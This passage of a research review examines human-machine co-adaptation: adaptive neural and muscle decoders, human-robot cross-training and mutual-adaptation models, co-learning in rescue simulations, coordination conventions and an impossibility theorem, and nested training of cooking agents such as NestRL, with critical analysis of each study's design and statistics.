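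Slow adaptation is not always better either, since many successful decoders for implanted electrodes adapt rapidly. Madduri suggests that users of these decoders, who had more experience than the beginners in her study, may have learned at a different rate, and the type of signal could matter too. A rule that sets the speed of adaptation in seconds or days would therefore be hard to apply across devices.

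### Newer trials

Several recent trials change more than one thing at once, so the effect of joint learning is hard to isolate. *Simultaneous Three-Degrees-of-Freedom Prosthetic Control Based on Linear Regression and Closed-Loop Training Protocol* compares joint training with a procedure in which participants make the required movements without seeing the result. Any advantage of joint training could come from the feedback, the adapting decoder, or both. A third group that received feedback from a fixed decoder would separate the two effects.

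The same trial raises a problem with reusing recorded data. In ordinary calibration, engineers can record the signals and later use them to train a different controller. But in joint training, the recording contains the person's reactions to the decoder as it was at that moment, so the controller can learn only while the person is there. The researchers describe such a session as personal and non-transferable.

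An adaptive decoder also needs information about what the user meant to do. *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* gets this information from a game in which people move a crosshair over a planet and hold it there for three seconds. The software can infer the intended direction from the planet's position. The researchers then tested control in a separate targeting task, so that familiarity with the game alone could not produce a good score, and found improvements in both performance and resilience. Everyday life doesn't provide a known target like this. Amber Chou, another of Madduri's collaborators, has used people's eye movements instead, which could work for tasks such as drawing or scrolling.

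Other researchers try to help the user adapt. *Visual Feedback of Pattern Separability Improves Myoelectric Decoding Performance* (2025) describes a display that shows people, as they move, how well the software can tell their muscle patterns apart, so they can adjust a movement that it confuses with another. The paper criticises methods that update only the classifier, because they leave the user out and make some errors hard to correct.

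But more information does not always help. Sasha Burckhardt, a student on Madduri's team, showed people a circular plot of activity in all 64 muscle channels before they used the cursor. The plot confused them and made their performance worse. One plausible reason is that it showed how strong each signal was but not how the decoder would use it.

Two more studies extend this research to groups of users. *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (2025) adapts Madduri's cursor task to compare decoders that learn from one person with decoders that also learn from other people's data without collecting all of it in one place. It compares their privacy as well as their performance. Shared learning complicates the two-learner problem because a user's decoder may change in response to someone else's behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding*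 (2025) examines ways of updating decoders in a large group of people over a long period. It treats user learning and decoder adaptation as closely linked, but notes that some decoder stability tends to help users learn.

Yamagami, Madduri and colleagues (2023) report better performance with co-adaptation in *Co-Adaptation Improves Performance in a Dynamic Human-Machine Interface*. This alone does not establish stability in any of the five senses of the term.

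Speech interfaces add a third possible source of improvement, because they often use a language model that favours likely sentences. If a user makes fewer errors after a month, the user may be producing clearer signals, the decoder may have adapted, or the language model may have become better at predicting words. *From Neurons to Conversation* recommends measuring these contributions separately and reporting learning curves and changes within sessions. Separate measurement matters most when someone wants to say something unusual. A strong language model can make ordinary sentences more accurate without making the brain signals easier to decode, and may then replace an unlikely word with a common one the user did not intend.

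## Evidence from robots and synthetic teammates

A cursor or a prosthetic hand moves in response to its user's signals, but a robot at a workbench can follow its own plan, so the person and the robot have to coordinate who does what and when. The person can correct the robot until it does what they want, or each can try the other's job.

### Swapping jobs with a robot

Human teams often use cross-training, in which members switch places to learn each other's roles. *Human-robot cross-training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) compared a robot trained this way with one that people corrected through rewards. This is the direct comparison in robotics that comes closest to testing joint learning against one-way correction.

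The 36 participants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed screws in three positions for the robot to drill. Some wanted to place all the screws first, while others wanted the robot to drill each one before they placed the next. Everyone described their preferred method, and the experimenters then gave the robot a clearly different starting plan.

Training took place in a virtual environment. People in the cross-training group alternated between placing the screws and drilling. When they placed the screws, the software counted their actions in each situation to predict them better. When they drilled, it added a fixed bonus to the value of every action they chose. After each pair of rounds, it recalculated the plan with the highest expected reward. People in the other group always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. A standard reinforcement-learning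 algorithm adjusted the robot's plan to favour highly rated actions. The experimenters tuned this algorithm for the task, so it was not a deliberately weak baseline.

Nikolaidis and Shah also used the counts to measure convergence. Suppose the software starts with counts of two left choices and two right choices. If the person then chooses left three times, the estimated probability of left rises from 1/2 to 5/7, and the software's uncertainty (its entropy) falls from 1 bit to 0.86. They averaged this uncertainty over the situations that arise when the pair works in the person's preferred way. By the end of training, it had fallen significantly further in the cross-training group (p = 0.04).

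However, that analysis left out the eight people who changed their preference during training. They may well have adapted most, so the result mainly shows the robot converging on people whose preference stayed the same.

After training, everyone did the task with a real industrial robot called Abbie.

| Measure | Cross-training | Rewards | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the person's preferred drilling actions that matched the robot's plan | 96% | 75% | < 0.01 |
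| Time with both moving | 5.4 s | 3.2 s | 0.02 |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.2 s | 10.2 s | 0.04 |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.6 s | 9.2 s | 0.04 |
| Trust that the robot would do the right thing at the right time (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 2.8 | < 0.01 |

The times depend on the order in which a person likes to work, so they cover only the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one. Nikolaidis and Shah put the reduction in people's waiting time at 41 per cent, but their own averages give 29 per cent. (The reward group waited 41 per cent longer than the cross-training group, which is not the same thing.)

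The experimenters did not publish standardised effect sizes. If the two groups were about equal in size, the published averages and spreads imply a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations in simultaneous movement, 1.1 in the person's waiting time and 1.2 in the robot's. These are large effects, but with only 20 people, each estimate could be off by nearly one standard deviation in either direction. The experimenters did not compare how long the whole job took. Cross-training sessions also lasted slightly longer, though frequent interruptions made it impossible to measure reliably how much longer, so extra practice may explain some of the advantage.

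It is harder to tell whether the robot or the person did the learning. A demonstration shows the robot which action the person wants, whereas a bad rating only rules out the action the robot just tried. The cross-trained robot therefore got more useful information, and it might have performed better even if its partner had learned nothing from the training. But some people in the reward group stood back while the robot was moving, and others waited because they were unsure what it would do next. Cross-training may have given people a better idea of what to expect. To test this, researchers could give people from both groups a robot that already had the right plan. If the cross-trained people still waited less, they must have learned something useful themselves.

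*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), Nikolaidis's later overview of this research, classifies cross-training as robot adaptation, with the person as leader and the robot as assistant. By that classification, the experiment compared two ways of correcting a robot, one of which also gave the person a chance to learn.

Cross-training also has a practical drawback, because every new user has to go through it and complex tasks need many rounds. The overview describes a shortcut for a hand-finishing job in which people mostly used a few of the many possible sequences of actions. The software grouped earlier users into types, so the robot only had to work out which type a newcomer belonged to. This is one-way adaptation, but it is designed for changes of partner, which the cross-training experiment did not test.

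### A model of people who may follow or insist

A robot that learns a person's preference will also learn a bad one. Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a table out of a room. The robot's sensors face forward, so the pair is more likely to get through the door safely if the robot faces it. The person may not know this and may start turning the table the other way.

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues developed the bounded-memory adaptation model in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*. In the model, a mode is a complete way of doing the task. At every step, the person follows one mode and judges from the last k steps which mode the robot is following. If the two modes differ, the person switches to the robot's with probability α, called the person's adaptability, and keeps their own with probability 1 − α. The memory is short because people working quickly are assumed not to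 have time to analyse everything that has happened so far. In the table task, k was 3.

The robot can't observe α directly, but it can learn about it by disagreeing with the person and seeing whether they switch or insist. It starts with a probability for each of five values of α. If the person switches, it multiplies each probability by the corresponding α; if the person insists, it multiplies by 1 − α. It then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Starting with equal probabilities gives the following estimates.

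| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any disagreement | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| The person insists once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| The person insists twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
| The person switches at once | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

Whether the robot should lead or yield depends on how much it can gain by leading. In a later experiment with a robot arm, reaching the better of two goals earned 11 points, reaching the other earned 10, and each step of disagreement lost 0.32. Suppose the arm is six steps from either goal and the robot knows that the person wants the worse one. If the robot disagrees for one step, there is an even chance that the person switches, and the robot can then continue to the better goal without further penalty. Switching gains one point, so disagreeing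 once gains 0.18 points on average after the penalty and is worth trying.

If the person insists, the chance that they will switch at the next step falls to a quarter. The robot then yields, because it would lose 0.07 points on average by trying again and 0.10 by insisting all the way to the goal. With three steps left to the goal, however, the robot goes ahead, because even a completely stubborn person can make it lose only 0.96 points, less than the one point it gains.

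The penalty for disagreement therefore determines how deferential the robot is. In this example, a robot with a penalty above 0.5 would never try to lead, and one with a penalty below a sixth would never yield. When two partners carry a table, the task itself supplies the penalty, because the table doesn't move if they push in opposite directions. With a joystick-controlled arm, only the robot moves anything, so it would ignore the user completely if it maximized only the task score. The designers have to add a penalty, and they set its size by judging how much the user's wishes should count.

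The model also leaves out much of human learning. It keeps α constant throughout the task, and the person can only switch between plans the designers listed, so it can't represent someone who gradually gets better at carrying tables or invents a third way through the door.

In the table experiment, 69 people clicked buttons to rotate a simulated table that they carried with a robot. The robot either used the model, had been cross-trained with the participant, or was fixed and always turned towards the better position. People were more likely to adopt the better plan with the robot that used the model than with the cross-trained one (p = 0.036). They also found the robot that used the model more trustworthy than the fixed one (p = 0.048). Everyone who worked with the fixed robot ended up using its plan, since there was no other way to finish.

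### Better performance or more trust

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) compared three kinds of robot: one that adapted to the person while trying to lead, one that only followed, and one that never adapted. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot and the robot adds its own control. The 51 participants used a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the experimenters then defined the other bottle as the better choice. In practice, the preferred bottle might be the worse choice because, for example, it is too heavy or harder to grasp.

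The arm had to estimate the person's goal as well as their adaptability, because joystick movements are imprecise and the same movement can lead towards either bottle. Modelling the person's memory with k = 1 was enough, since most people who changed their minds did so in response to the arm's last movement.

Everyone did the task three times. With the mutually adapting arm, 12 of 16 people went for the better bottle at least once, and 9 of 16 did so in the final trial. With the arm that followed, 15 of 17 people went for their original choice every time. The fixed arm always went for the better bottle, so it performed best by definition. The mutually adapting arm performed significantly worse than the fixed arm and significantly better than the arm that followed.

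The ranking for trust was different. The mutually adapting arm averaged 3.9 out of 5, significantly more than the fixed arm (p = 0.010). The arm that followed scored highest, but not significantly higher than the mutually adapting one. Ratings of how well the person and the robot collaborated showed the same pattern.

Part of the difference in trust may come from the instructions. The experimenters warned people in both adaptive conditions that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. The published procedure describes no such warning for the fixed condition, where the robot ignored people's inputs completely. If they were not warned, the surprise alone could have lowered their trust.

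The performance score also has a problem, because the robot in the fixed arm could not be wrong. Suppose instead that exactly one of the two choices is right, the robot's with probability q and otherwise the person's, and that the right choice still earns 11 points and the wrong one 10. The fixed arm would then average 10 + q points, and the arm in which the robot follows the person 11 − q. If people accept the robot's choice at the final trial's rate of 56 per cent, whether or not it is right, the mutually adapting arm would average 10.44 + 0.12q.

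That average never exceeds both of the others. The fixed arm does best when the robot is usually right, and the arm that follows the person does best when the person is usually right. Mutual adaptation could beat both only if people resisted more when the robot was wrong, but participants couldn't tell when it was, because nothing visible made one bottle better than the other.

The case for the mutually adapting arm therefore depends on trust. Nikolaidis and colleagues argue that people may stop using a robot they don't trust, which would hurt performance in the long run. That is plausible, but three trials in one sitting can't show it. A better test would let people switch the robot off or come back another day, and would also measure whether the pair's new habits lasted.

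### Asking people to change their plan

In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) added speech to the table-carrying task and tested it online with 151 people. One robot communicated only through its movements. A second could also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise." A third could instead say that it thought it knew the best way to do the task.

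Before the test, the researchers estimated from other participants how readily people give way. They calculated α for each person by dividing the number of switches by the number of disagreements, so someone who switched after the fourth disagreement had an α of 0.25. They separately estimated how often people obeyed a spoken command, and most obeyed immediately. The robots used both sets of estimates as their starting assumptions about new partners.

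With the silent robot, 60 per cent of people switched to the better plan, compared with 79 per cent when the robot could claim to know best and 100 per cent when it could give commands. The result for commands was significantly better than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. People's trust ratings for the silent and commanding robots were equivalent to within half a point on a five-point scale. Equivalence was not established for the robot that could claim to know best, and some participants didn't believe the claim. In a follow-up with 52 people, removing "I think" from the claim raised the share who switched to 90 per cent, but the increase was not significant and people still doubted the robot.

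These results make the adaptive part of the system look less important. If a short instruction persuades everyone, a fixed robot that gives the same instruction might do just as well, but the experiment did not test one. It was also easy for participants to obey, because they were clicking buttons in a web browser and had no strong reason to care which way the table turned. A carer with a good reason to move a patient a particular way would probably be harder to persuade, and the robot's ability to yield would matter more.

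The overview by Nikolaidis and colleagues models another way to change a person's mind, in which the person may learn the best response by observing the robot's actions and their outcomes. The robot may even fail on purpose to teach them. The lesson lasts beyond the current step because the person knows more about the robot. But a deliberate failure uses up time or materials, so it is more useful at the start of a long partnership than near its end.

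### Learning sequences in search and rescue

If people coordinate badly because they misunderstand the robot, it might help to teach them about it during the task. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested this in simulated rescue missions. In van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, 45 people each controlled a rescue worker on a laptop and searched an earthquake zone with a robot. They had four things to learn:

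- Mud slows both partners down.
- Severely wounded victims need two carriers.
- A door frame gives shelter from aftershocks.
- Jammed doors need joint effort.

In both groups, the robot gave hints through its behaviour, for example by moving back and forth in front of a jammed door. One group also went through planned learning sequences. If a person didn't respond to a hint, the robot explained the problem or asked the person to do something specific. If that failed, a simulated headquarters asked the person to think about what was going wrong. People in this group could also send explanations and instructions to the robot.

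The sequences improved people's understanding. In the group that had them, 65 per cent noticed that mud slowed the robot down, compared with 32 per cent in the other group. They were also better at recognising the signs of an approaching earthquake (78 against 36 per cent). All 23 people with the sequences could say where the robot would take shelter, but only 12 of the 22 without them could. Some people in the group without them had seen the robot standing in a door frame and concluded that it was doing nothing.

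Team performance hardly changed. People who had the sequences were caught in fewer earthquakes (an average of 8.5 hits against about 11), which was the only significant difference in performance. They and their robots also crossed less mud, but those differences could easily be due to chance. Everyone completed the mission, which meant saving every victim, so the number saved couldn't be used to compare the groups. The groups did not differ in how fluent they found the collaboration, although the sequences made the task more mentally demanding (9.7 against 6.6 on a 20-point scale).

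Van den Bosch's team suggest that the extra effort may reflect learning that would improve performance after more training. The task may also have been too easy for a better understanding to matter. For example, everyone quickly worked out how to open jammed doors, so that part of the test could not show a difference between the groups. An earlier Delft and TNO study, which van den Bosch and colleagues summarise, similarly found that learning sequences improved people's knowledge of the robot but not the team's fluency or performance. People in that study tended to treat the robot as a tool. In the newer version, which had more two-way communication, people interacted with the robot more.

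Neither result counts against joint learning itself, because the newer experiment only varied how much help the person got. The robot followed programmed rules. If someone stood still beside a severely wounded victim for long enough, a timer made the robot come over to help, which participants could take as a sign of learning. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation by changes in behaviour and does not mention learning, so a robot with a timer could meet the definition. Van den Bosch's team describe the work as a first step and plan to include the robot's learning later.

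Participants kept inventing mistaken explanations for the robot's behaviour. One saw it drive through mud and assumed that robots, unlike people, were allowed to. Another thought the robot would avoid mud by itself and saw no point in telling it to. Either belief would stop a person from correcting the robot, and a robot that learns only from correction would then keep making the same mistake. In a real co-learning team, a person's wrong idea about the machine can therefore limit what the machine learns.

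### Regular and flexible coordination

When a machine joins a team of people, it also affects how the people work with each other. Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and their colleagues studied this with crews of three who flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. The navigator, the photographer and the pilot each had different information, so they had to send each other the right messages at the right time. The navigator and the photographer were always human, while the pilot was a synthetic teammate (software that fills a crew member's role), a human beginner or an experienced experimenter who followed a script for good coordination.

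Crews with the synthetic pilot coordinated most rigidly, and crews with the beginner were the least stable. Crews with the experienced pilot fell in between. They performed better than the others and better understood what was happening when something unexpected came up.

A rigid crew can look stable because its messages follow the same pattern on every target. Suppose a pilot always asks for the next target's altitude limit immediately after a photograph. This works on a routine flight. But if the navigator changes the route halfway to a target, someone needs to ask again, and a pilot that only follows the sequence will fly on with the old limit. This crew would score well if researchers measured stability by variation, but poorly if they measured it by recovery from a disturbance.

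The comparison doesn't show that the synthetic pilot needed to learn from its crew, and it didn't include a synthetic pilot that did. The best pilot was a person who also worked from a script, but who knew the task well and could respond to events. Designers could write similar rules into a machine that doesn't learn, such as requesting new information whenever the route changes instead of after every photograph. To find out whether learning adds anything beyond such rules, researchers would need to test crews on disturbances that neither the designers nor the machine had met before.

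## Conventions that work for only one pair

Suppose a warehouse worker and a robot repeatedly meet in a narrow aisle. They pass if both keep to their own left or both to their own right, and otherwise they block each other. Each encounter scores 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

| | Robot keeps left | Robot keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Worker keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

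Left and right work equally well for a worker and a robot, and once the pair has settled on one, neither partner gains by changing alone. Such a choice is called a convention, and chance decides which one a pair learns. If half of all pairs settle on left and half on right, a worker who switches to a robot from another pair has an even chance of being blocked, even though both have mastered the task.

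The same thing happens in the gain model, where many combinations of human and machine gain work equally well. If a person with a gain of 2 and a person with a gain of 0.5 have each settled with a machine that suits them and then swap machines, the first moves four units instead of one and the second moves a quarter of a unit.

### When both partners switch

Two adaptive partners may also struggle to reach a convention. If each copies what the other did last time, a worker on the left and a robot on the right will both switch sides, block each other again, and keep switching forever.

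Some randomness in changing sides helps. If each partner changes sides with probability s after a failed encounter, they pass next time only if exactly one of them changes, which has a probability of 2s(1 − s), never more than a half. When both are likely to change sides (s = 0.9), the probability of passing is only 18 per cent, and they need 5.6 further encounters on average. If the robot never changes and the worker changes with a probability of 0.9, they need an average of only 1.1.

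Partners with long memories cause a different problem. In fictitious play, a standard model of learning in games, a player chooses the best response to everything the other player has done so far. If the worker has kept left 100 times, a robot that learns this way won't move to the right until the worker has kept right 101 times. A worker who kept right for only 50 encounters would conclude that switching doesn't work.

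### Why no learner can cooperate with everyone

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that this difficulty has no general solution. Their learner knows the task and the scores but not how the partner behaves. The proof covers "open-ended" partners, for whom each action the learner could commit to permanently has a fixed long-run average score, whatever the learner did before. Such a partner therefore forgives every mistake, and the learner only has to find the right action and stick to it. This class includes players who use fictitious play in a fully cooperative game, but not partners who permanently stop cooperating after one mistake.

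The learner's regret is the average score it could have had with the best fixed action, minus the average it actually gets. In a game with N actions, where matching the partner scores 1 and anything else scores 0, every learning method has some open-ended partner with which

regret ≥ ½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where δ can be as small as one likes.

The proof constructs a partner to defeat each kind of learner. If the learner eventually stops exploring, the partner acts at random until the learner has almost certainly settled, then matches only the action the learner was least likely to settle on. The learner then averages about 1/N, when that one action would have scored 1.

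If the learner never stops exploring, the partner predicts how long the learner will try each action and acts at random for slightly longer. Any action would have scored 1 if the learner had kept to it, but the learner always switches too soon. The formula covers all learners, including those for which chance determines whether they ever stop exploring.

| Minimum regret with the worst partner (δ close to 0) | 3 actions | 10 actions | 100 actions |
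|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that eventually stops exploring | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Learner that never stops exploring | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Any learner | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The theorem rules out a single method that works with every partner in the class, but it doesn't show that any particular partner is impossible to coordinate with. With a robot that uses fictitious play, a worker who picks either side of the aisle and stays there will eventually succeed. The theorem also doesn't rule out a reliable learner for the aisle, because the general bound is zero when there are two actions.

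The proof also relies on partners that know the learner's method completely and use that knowledge to make cooperation fail, which people don't usually do. Against some learners, no computer program could carry out the partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a learner that runs on a computer could succeed with every open-ended partner that also runs on one.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt for a sensible reason. For example, a partner might use a complicated adaptive strategy only if it expects to do better than with a simple one. Another option is to assume a cognitive hierarchy, in which a level-0 partner behaves the same way whatever the other does, a level-1 partner adapts to level-0 behaviour, and a level-2 partner takes into account that a level-1 partner will adapt. In the aisle, a level-2 robot would hold its course because it expects the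 worker to change sides. Loftin and Oliehoek leave finding a learning method with guarantees under either assumption to future work.

### Varied partners and quick guesses

Agents trained only with copies of themselves tend to develop rigid habits. The usual remedy is to train each agent with many different partners. Some methods include earlier, less skilled versions of each partner, and others reward the set of partners for being varied. But variety alone does not teach an agent to adapt. *NestRL* points out that the agent may learn one compromise that works tolerably with every partner, or ignore its partner altogether. The training partners also usually follow fixed strategies, so the agent never sees a partner adapt to it.

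A second remedy is for the agent to work out during the task what kind of partner it has. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a system called TALENTS that does this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game often used to study teamwork. A neural network compresses recordings of many agents' play into a small set of numbers, and the system groups similar styles. It then trains one cooperating agent with simulated partners from every group, and gives the agent each partner's group as an input. With a new partner, the system compares the action predicted for each group with what the partner does, and favours the groups whose predictions are accurate.

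People may change strategy partway through, so the system uses a method called fixed share, which keeps every group's weight above zero. In an invented example with two groups, each action is three times as likely from a partner in the right group as from one in the wrong group. After 20 actions that fit group A, the partner switches to group B's strategy. Ordinary updating takes 21 more actions to favour B. If the system also redistributes 5 per cent of the total weight equally between the groups after each action, it takes three.

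In agent-only tests and an online study with people, TALENTS outperformed the existing methods it was compared with. Fixed share is guaranteed to predict nearly as well as the best sequence of groups, provided the partner does not switch too often. This guarantee applies only to the actions the partner actually took, not to what the partner would have done if the agent had behaved differently, so it does not contradict the impossibility theorem.

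### Nested training

*NestRL* turns the cognitive hierarchy into a training procedure. Its main task is a version of Overcooked in which two cooks stand on opposite sides of a divider. They can make any of three salads, but each salad needs one ingredient from each side, and the cooks can't talk. They have 40 steps to chop both ingredients, put them on a shared plate and deliver the salad. A round is five such episodes with the same partner.

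The level-0 partners are three hand-written programs that each make only one type of salad. Level-1 partners train with all three, so they have to find out which salad the other cook is making. They learn to wait, and they chose a salad after the level-0 partner did in 85.5 per cent of the episodes in which a salad reached the plate. The level-2 agent then trains with ten level-1 partners. Each level stays frozen while the next one learns. The final agent's network also stays fixed during use, but the agent adjusts its behaviour to its partner using a memory of earlier steps and episodes.

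The level-2 agent learns to go first because its training partners wait. It chose before its new partners in 79.6 per cent of episodes. The earlier methods did so in 23 to 46 per cent and often ended in deadlock. When the level-2 agent led, its partner's first ingredient was for the same salad 84 per cent of the time.

A harder version has six salads, and each partner can make only two of them. Leading is not enough here, because the partner may be unable to follow. The table gives success rates with level-1 partners that the agents had not trained with.

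| | Every partner can make every salad | Each partner can make only two of six |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, trained with fixed partners | 35–56% | 28–41% |
| NestRL's own network, trained with fixed partners | 63% | not reported |
| NestRL's own network, nested training | 82% | 77% |
| GPT-6.1, a language model with no training on the task | 89% | 33% |

In the easier version, the experimenters also gave the five earlier methods nested training, and all five improved, to averages between 68 and 92 per cent. This is strong evidence that the training partners mattered more than the design of the network. However, the scores of three of the five then varied more from partner to partner. The earlier methods did not get nested training in the harder version, so NestRL's network could explain part of the large gap there.

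The language model's 89 per cent suggests that the easier version mainly rewards taking the initiative. Every partner can follow the agent's lead and every salad earns the same, so an agent could do well by always starting the same salad. The harder version tests adaptation better. In it, the level-2 agent picks up one ingredient and watches how its partner reacts. Partners responded after a median of 12 steps if they could use that ingredient and 29 if they could not.

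The agent was poor at recovering from a wrong first choice, though. In 61 per cent of these cases it switched to something its partner could make, but only 21 per cent of those switches led to success, so it succeeded in about one in eight of these cases. Most of its success came from choosing correctly the first time, which it did in 87 per cent of episodes, probably because it remembered earlier episodes with the same partner.

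A second task tested whether nested agents can also follow. Two agents had to stand beside the same piece of fruit and collect it at the same moment. The nested agent succeeded 86 per cent of the time with new adaptive partners, against 58 per cent for the next best method. It succeeded 94 per cent of the time with fixed partners that each collected only one kind of fruit, so it could not have been leading every time.

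### What the theorem rules out

Agents that learn together may also develop private signals. For example, a cook might stand beside the plate to mean "tomatoes today", which would mean nothing to a cook from another pair. *NestRL* defines a signalling convention as a solution that depends on an arbitrary habit of this kind and is incompatible with every other solution. Its theorem states that nested training never produces one, at any level, under three assumptions:

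- People write the level-0 partners by hand, without any signalling conventions.
- Each new agent gets the highest possible average score with at least two lower-level partners, drawn with equal probability, and some strategy exists that is a best response to all of them.
- The lower-level partners stay frozen while the new agent learns.

The proof starts at level 1. By the second assumption, a level-1 agent cooperates perfectly with every level-0 partner, and none of those partners uses private signals. A signalling convention works only with a partner who shares it, so the level-1 agent cannot have one. The same argument then applies to level 2, and so on.

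The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, which is hard to satisfy. An agent that has to find out what its partner is doing will usually take longer than one that knew from the start. In the fruit task, each step subtracts 0.1 points, so a strategy that is perfect with every partner will rarely exist. The definition is also narrow. A habit that confuses most new partners but suits a few would not count as a signalling convention, and an agent without private signals can still cooperate badly.

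The cross-play matrix described earlier shows more directly how much joint training can depend on a particular partner. The jointly trained agents succeeded in every episode with their own partners, but in only 18.75 per cent with new ones. Agents with nested training lost between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points with new partners. The gap between the two methods was probably widened by the choice of new partners, since those given to the nested agents had learned to adapt, while those given to the jointly trained agents had fixed habits of their own.

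### Twenty-five people in the kitchen

*NestRL* tested the method with 25 participants recruited online. Each played two rounds with the level-2 agent and two with PACE, the strongest of the earlier methods. The pairs delivered 79.6 per cent of salads with the level-2 agent and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = 0.024). The published test statistic implies that the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 51 percentage points. Participants also felt less rushed with the level-2 agent and found it more adaptive (4.4 against 2.6 on a seven-point scale).

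Success rose over the five episodes of a round with the level-2 agent and stayed flat with PACE, a significant difference (p = 0.008). The team attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person. But people were learning too, and an agent that goes first is easy to learn from, so some of the improvement may have come from their learning. Repeating a round with the agent's memory wiped after each episode would help separate the two effects. The study also used the easier kitchen, where a pair's choice of salad doesn't affect the score.

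*ConventionPlay* (2026) addresses settings where some conventions are better than others. Like NestRL, it trains an agent with partners that have learned to adapt, but it also includes fixed partners in the final stage. With a fixed partner, the agent tests whether a better convention is possible and then goes along with the partner's choice. With an adaptive partner, it keeps heading for the most valuable goal, then the second most valuable, until the partner follows. The table-carrying robot similarly tested how willing people were to switch plans, but this agent learns when to insist.

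An early version of *ConventionPlay* had trouble telling conventions apart when they earned similar scores, which would be a problem in a kitchen task where every salad earns the same score. The newer version relies on how well agents from different pairs score together, and it has still been tested only on small sets of conventions. The NestRL experiments did not include *ConventionPlay*, so it is unknown which of the two works better with people.

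### People who changed partners

The most direct evidence from people comes from a marble maze. A robot arm holds a square tray with a ball that has to roll through a gap and into a hole. The person tilts the tray in one direction and a learning agent tilts it in the other, so neither can succeed alone.

In the first trial, reported in *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (2019), ten people each trained an agent and then played with a human expert instead of the agent. Five did about as well with their agent as with the expert, and the other five did worse with the agent. All five who did as well with their agent had gotten the ball into the hole more than twice in the first 500 steps, which took less than two minutes. The agent was rewarded only when the ball went in, so it had little to learn from in pairs without early luck.

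In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020) had seven people switch AI partners. Each person first trained with one agent for 80 trials of up to 40 seconds. The experimenters then froze the agents, and each person played ten trials with each of four agents that other people had trained, and twenty with their own. Nobody knew which agent was which.

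Changing partners hurt people who had formed a good partnership with their agent and helped people who had formed a bad one. Three people did consistently well with their own agents but had mediocre and erratic scores with one of the others. Three of the weaker players did better with that agent than with their own. One of them, who had done badly throughout training, matched the best scores in the experiment after switching to a different agent.

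Shafti and colleagues measured how alike the agents were by comparing their actions in about 1.3 million combinations of ball position, tray angle and speed. People generally did better with agents that resembled their own. The expert's agent was among the most similar to the others and the most successful, but this may be partly because all seven people had started from an agent that the expert had briefly trained. The experiment had too few people and too few trials, only ten per new partner, to show how quickly a new pair would recover. Kumar and colleagues list an even smaller study, a marble-maze experiment with a sample of two.

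Testing the same few people repeatedly can also hide the problem. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) reports a pilot study of an existing agent for a treasure-hunting game. With one of the game's strategies, the agent finished the game with only 25 per cent of participants. The agent's designers had reported success rates of 85 to 100 per cent, but they had tested it with four people who used it repeatedly and had probably learned how to play with it.

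### Starting from someone else's partner

If bad partnerships come from unlucky beginnings, a new user could start with an agent that someone else has trained. Tsitos and Dagioglou (2022), in *Enhancing Team Performance with Transfer Learning During Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Learning*, tested this with a simpler task. A person and an agent each controlled one direction of a robot arm and had to bring a laser dot to the centre of a square. For eight people, the agent often used actions from another agent trained by an expert, but less often as training went on. For another eight, the agent learned from scratch.

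By the end, the pairs with borrowed knowledge won almost all of their ten test games, and the others won fewer than two. Tsitos and Dagioglou report that borrowing cut training time from 73.1 to 33.7 minutes. But everyone played the same 150 games, each ending with a win or after 30 seconds, so training could last at most 75 minutes. The shorter time mostly reflects more wins and doesn't show how long people needed to become competent.

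The same experiment had two exceptions. One person whose agent learned from scratch happened to win three games in the first batch and had won 25 out of 40 by the fourth, while the next best in that group had won five. The analysis excluded this person as an outlier. The other exception was the expert, who had about ten hours of practice and trained a completely new agent to win every test game after the first batch. A beginner and an untrained agent usually failed together, but either could learn from a skilled partner. This fits the idea of ordering who adapts to whom, although an expert also gives the agent many more successes to learn from.

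### A close fit or a replaceable partner

In the kitchen results, jointly trained agents succeeded 100 per cent of the time with their own partners and 18.75 per cent with new ones. The NestRL agent's success rates were about 95 and 82 per cent, respectively. Joint training therefore gains about 5 points with a familiar partner and loses about 63 with a new one, so it gives a higher overall success rate only if the agent spends more than about 93 per cent of its time with the partner it trained with.

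These agents had stopped learning, so they could not build a new convention after a change. People can, and so can a machine that keeps learning. When a person works with such a machine, as in the parts-sorting example, the value of a close fit depends on how often partners change and how quickly new partners get used to each other.

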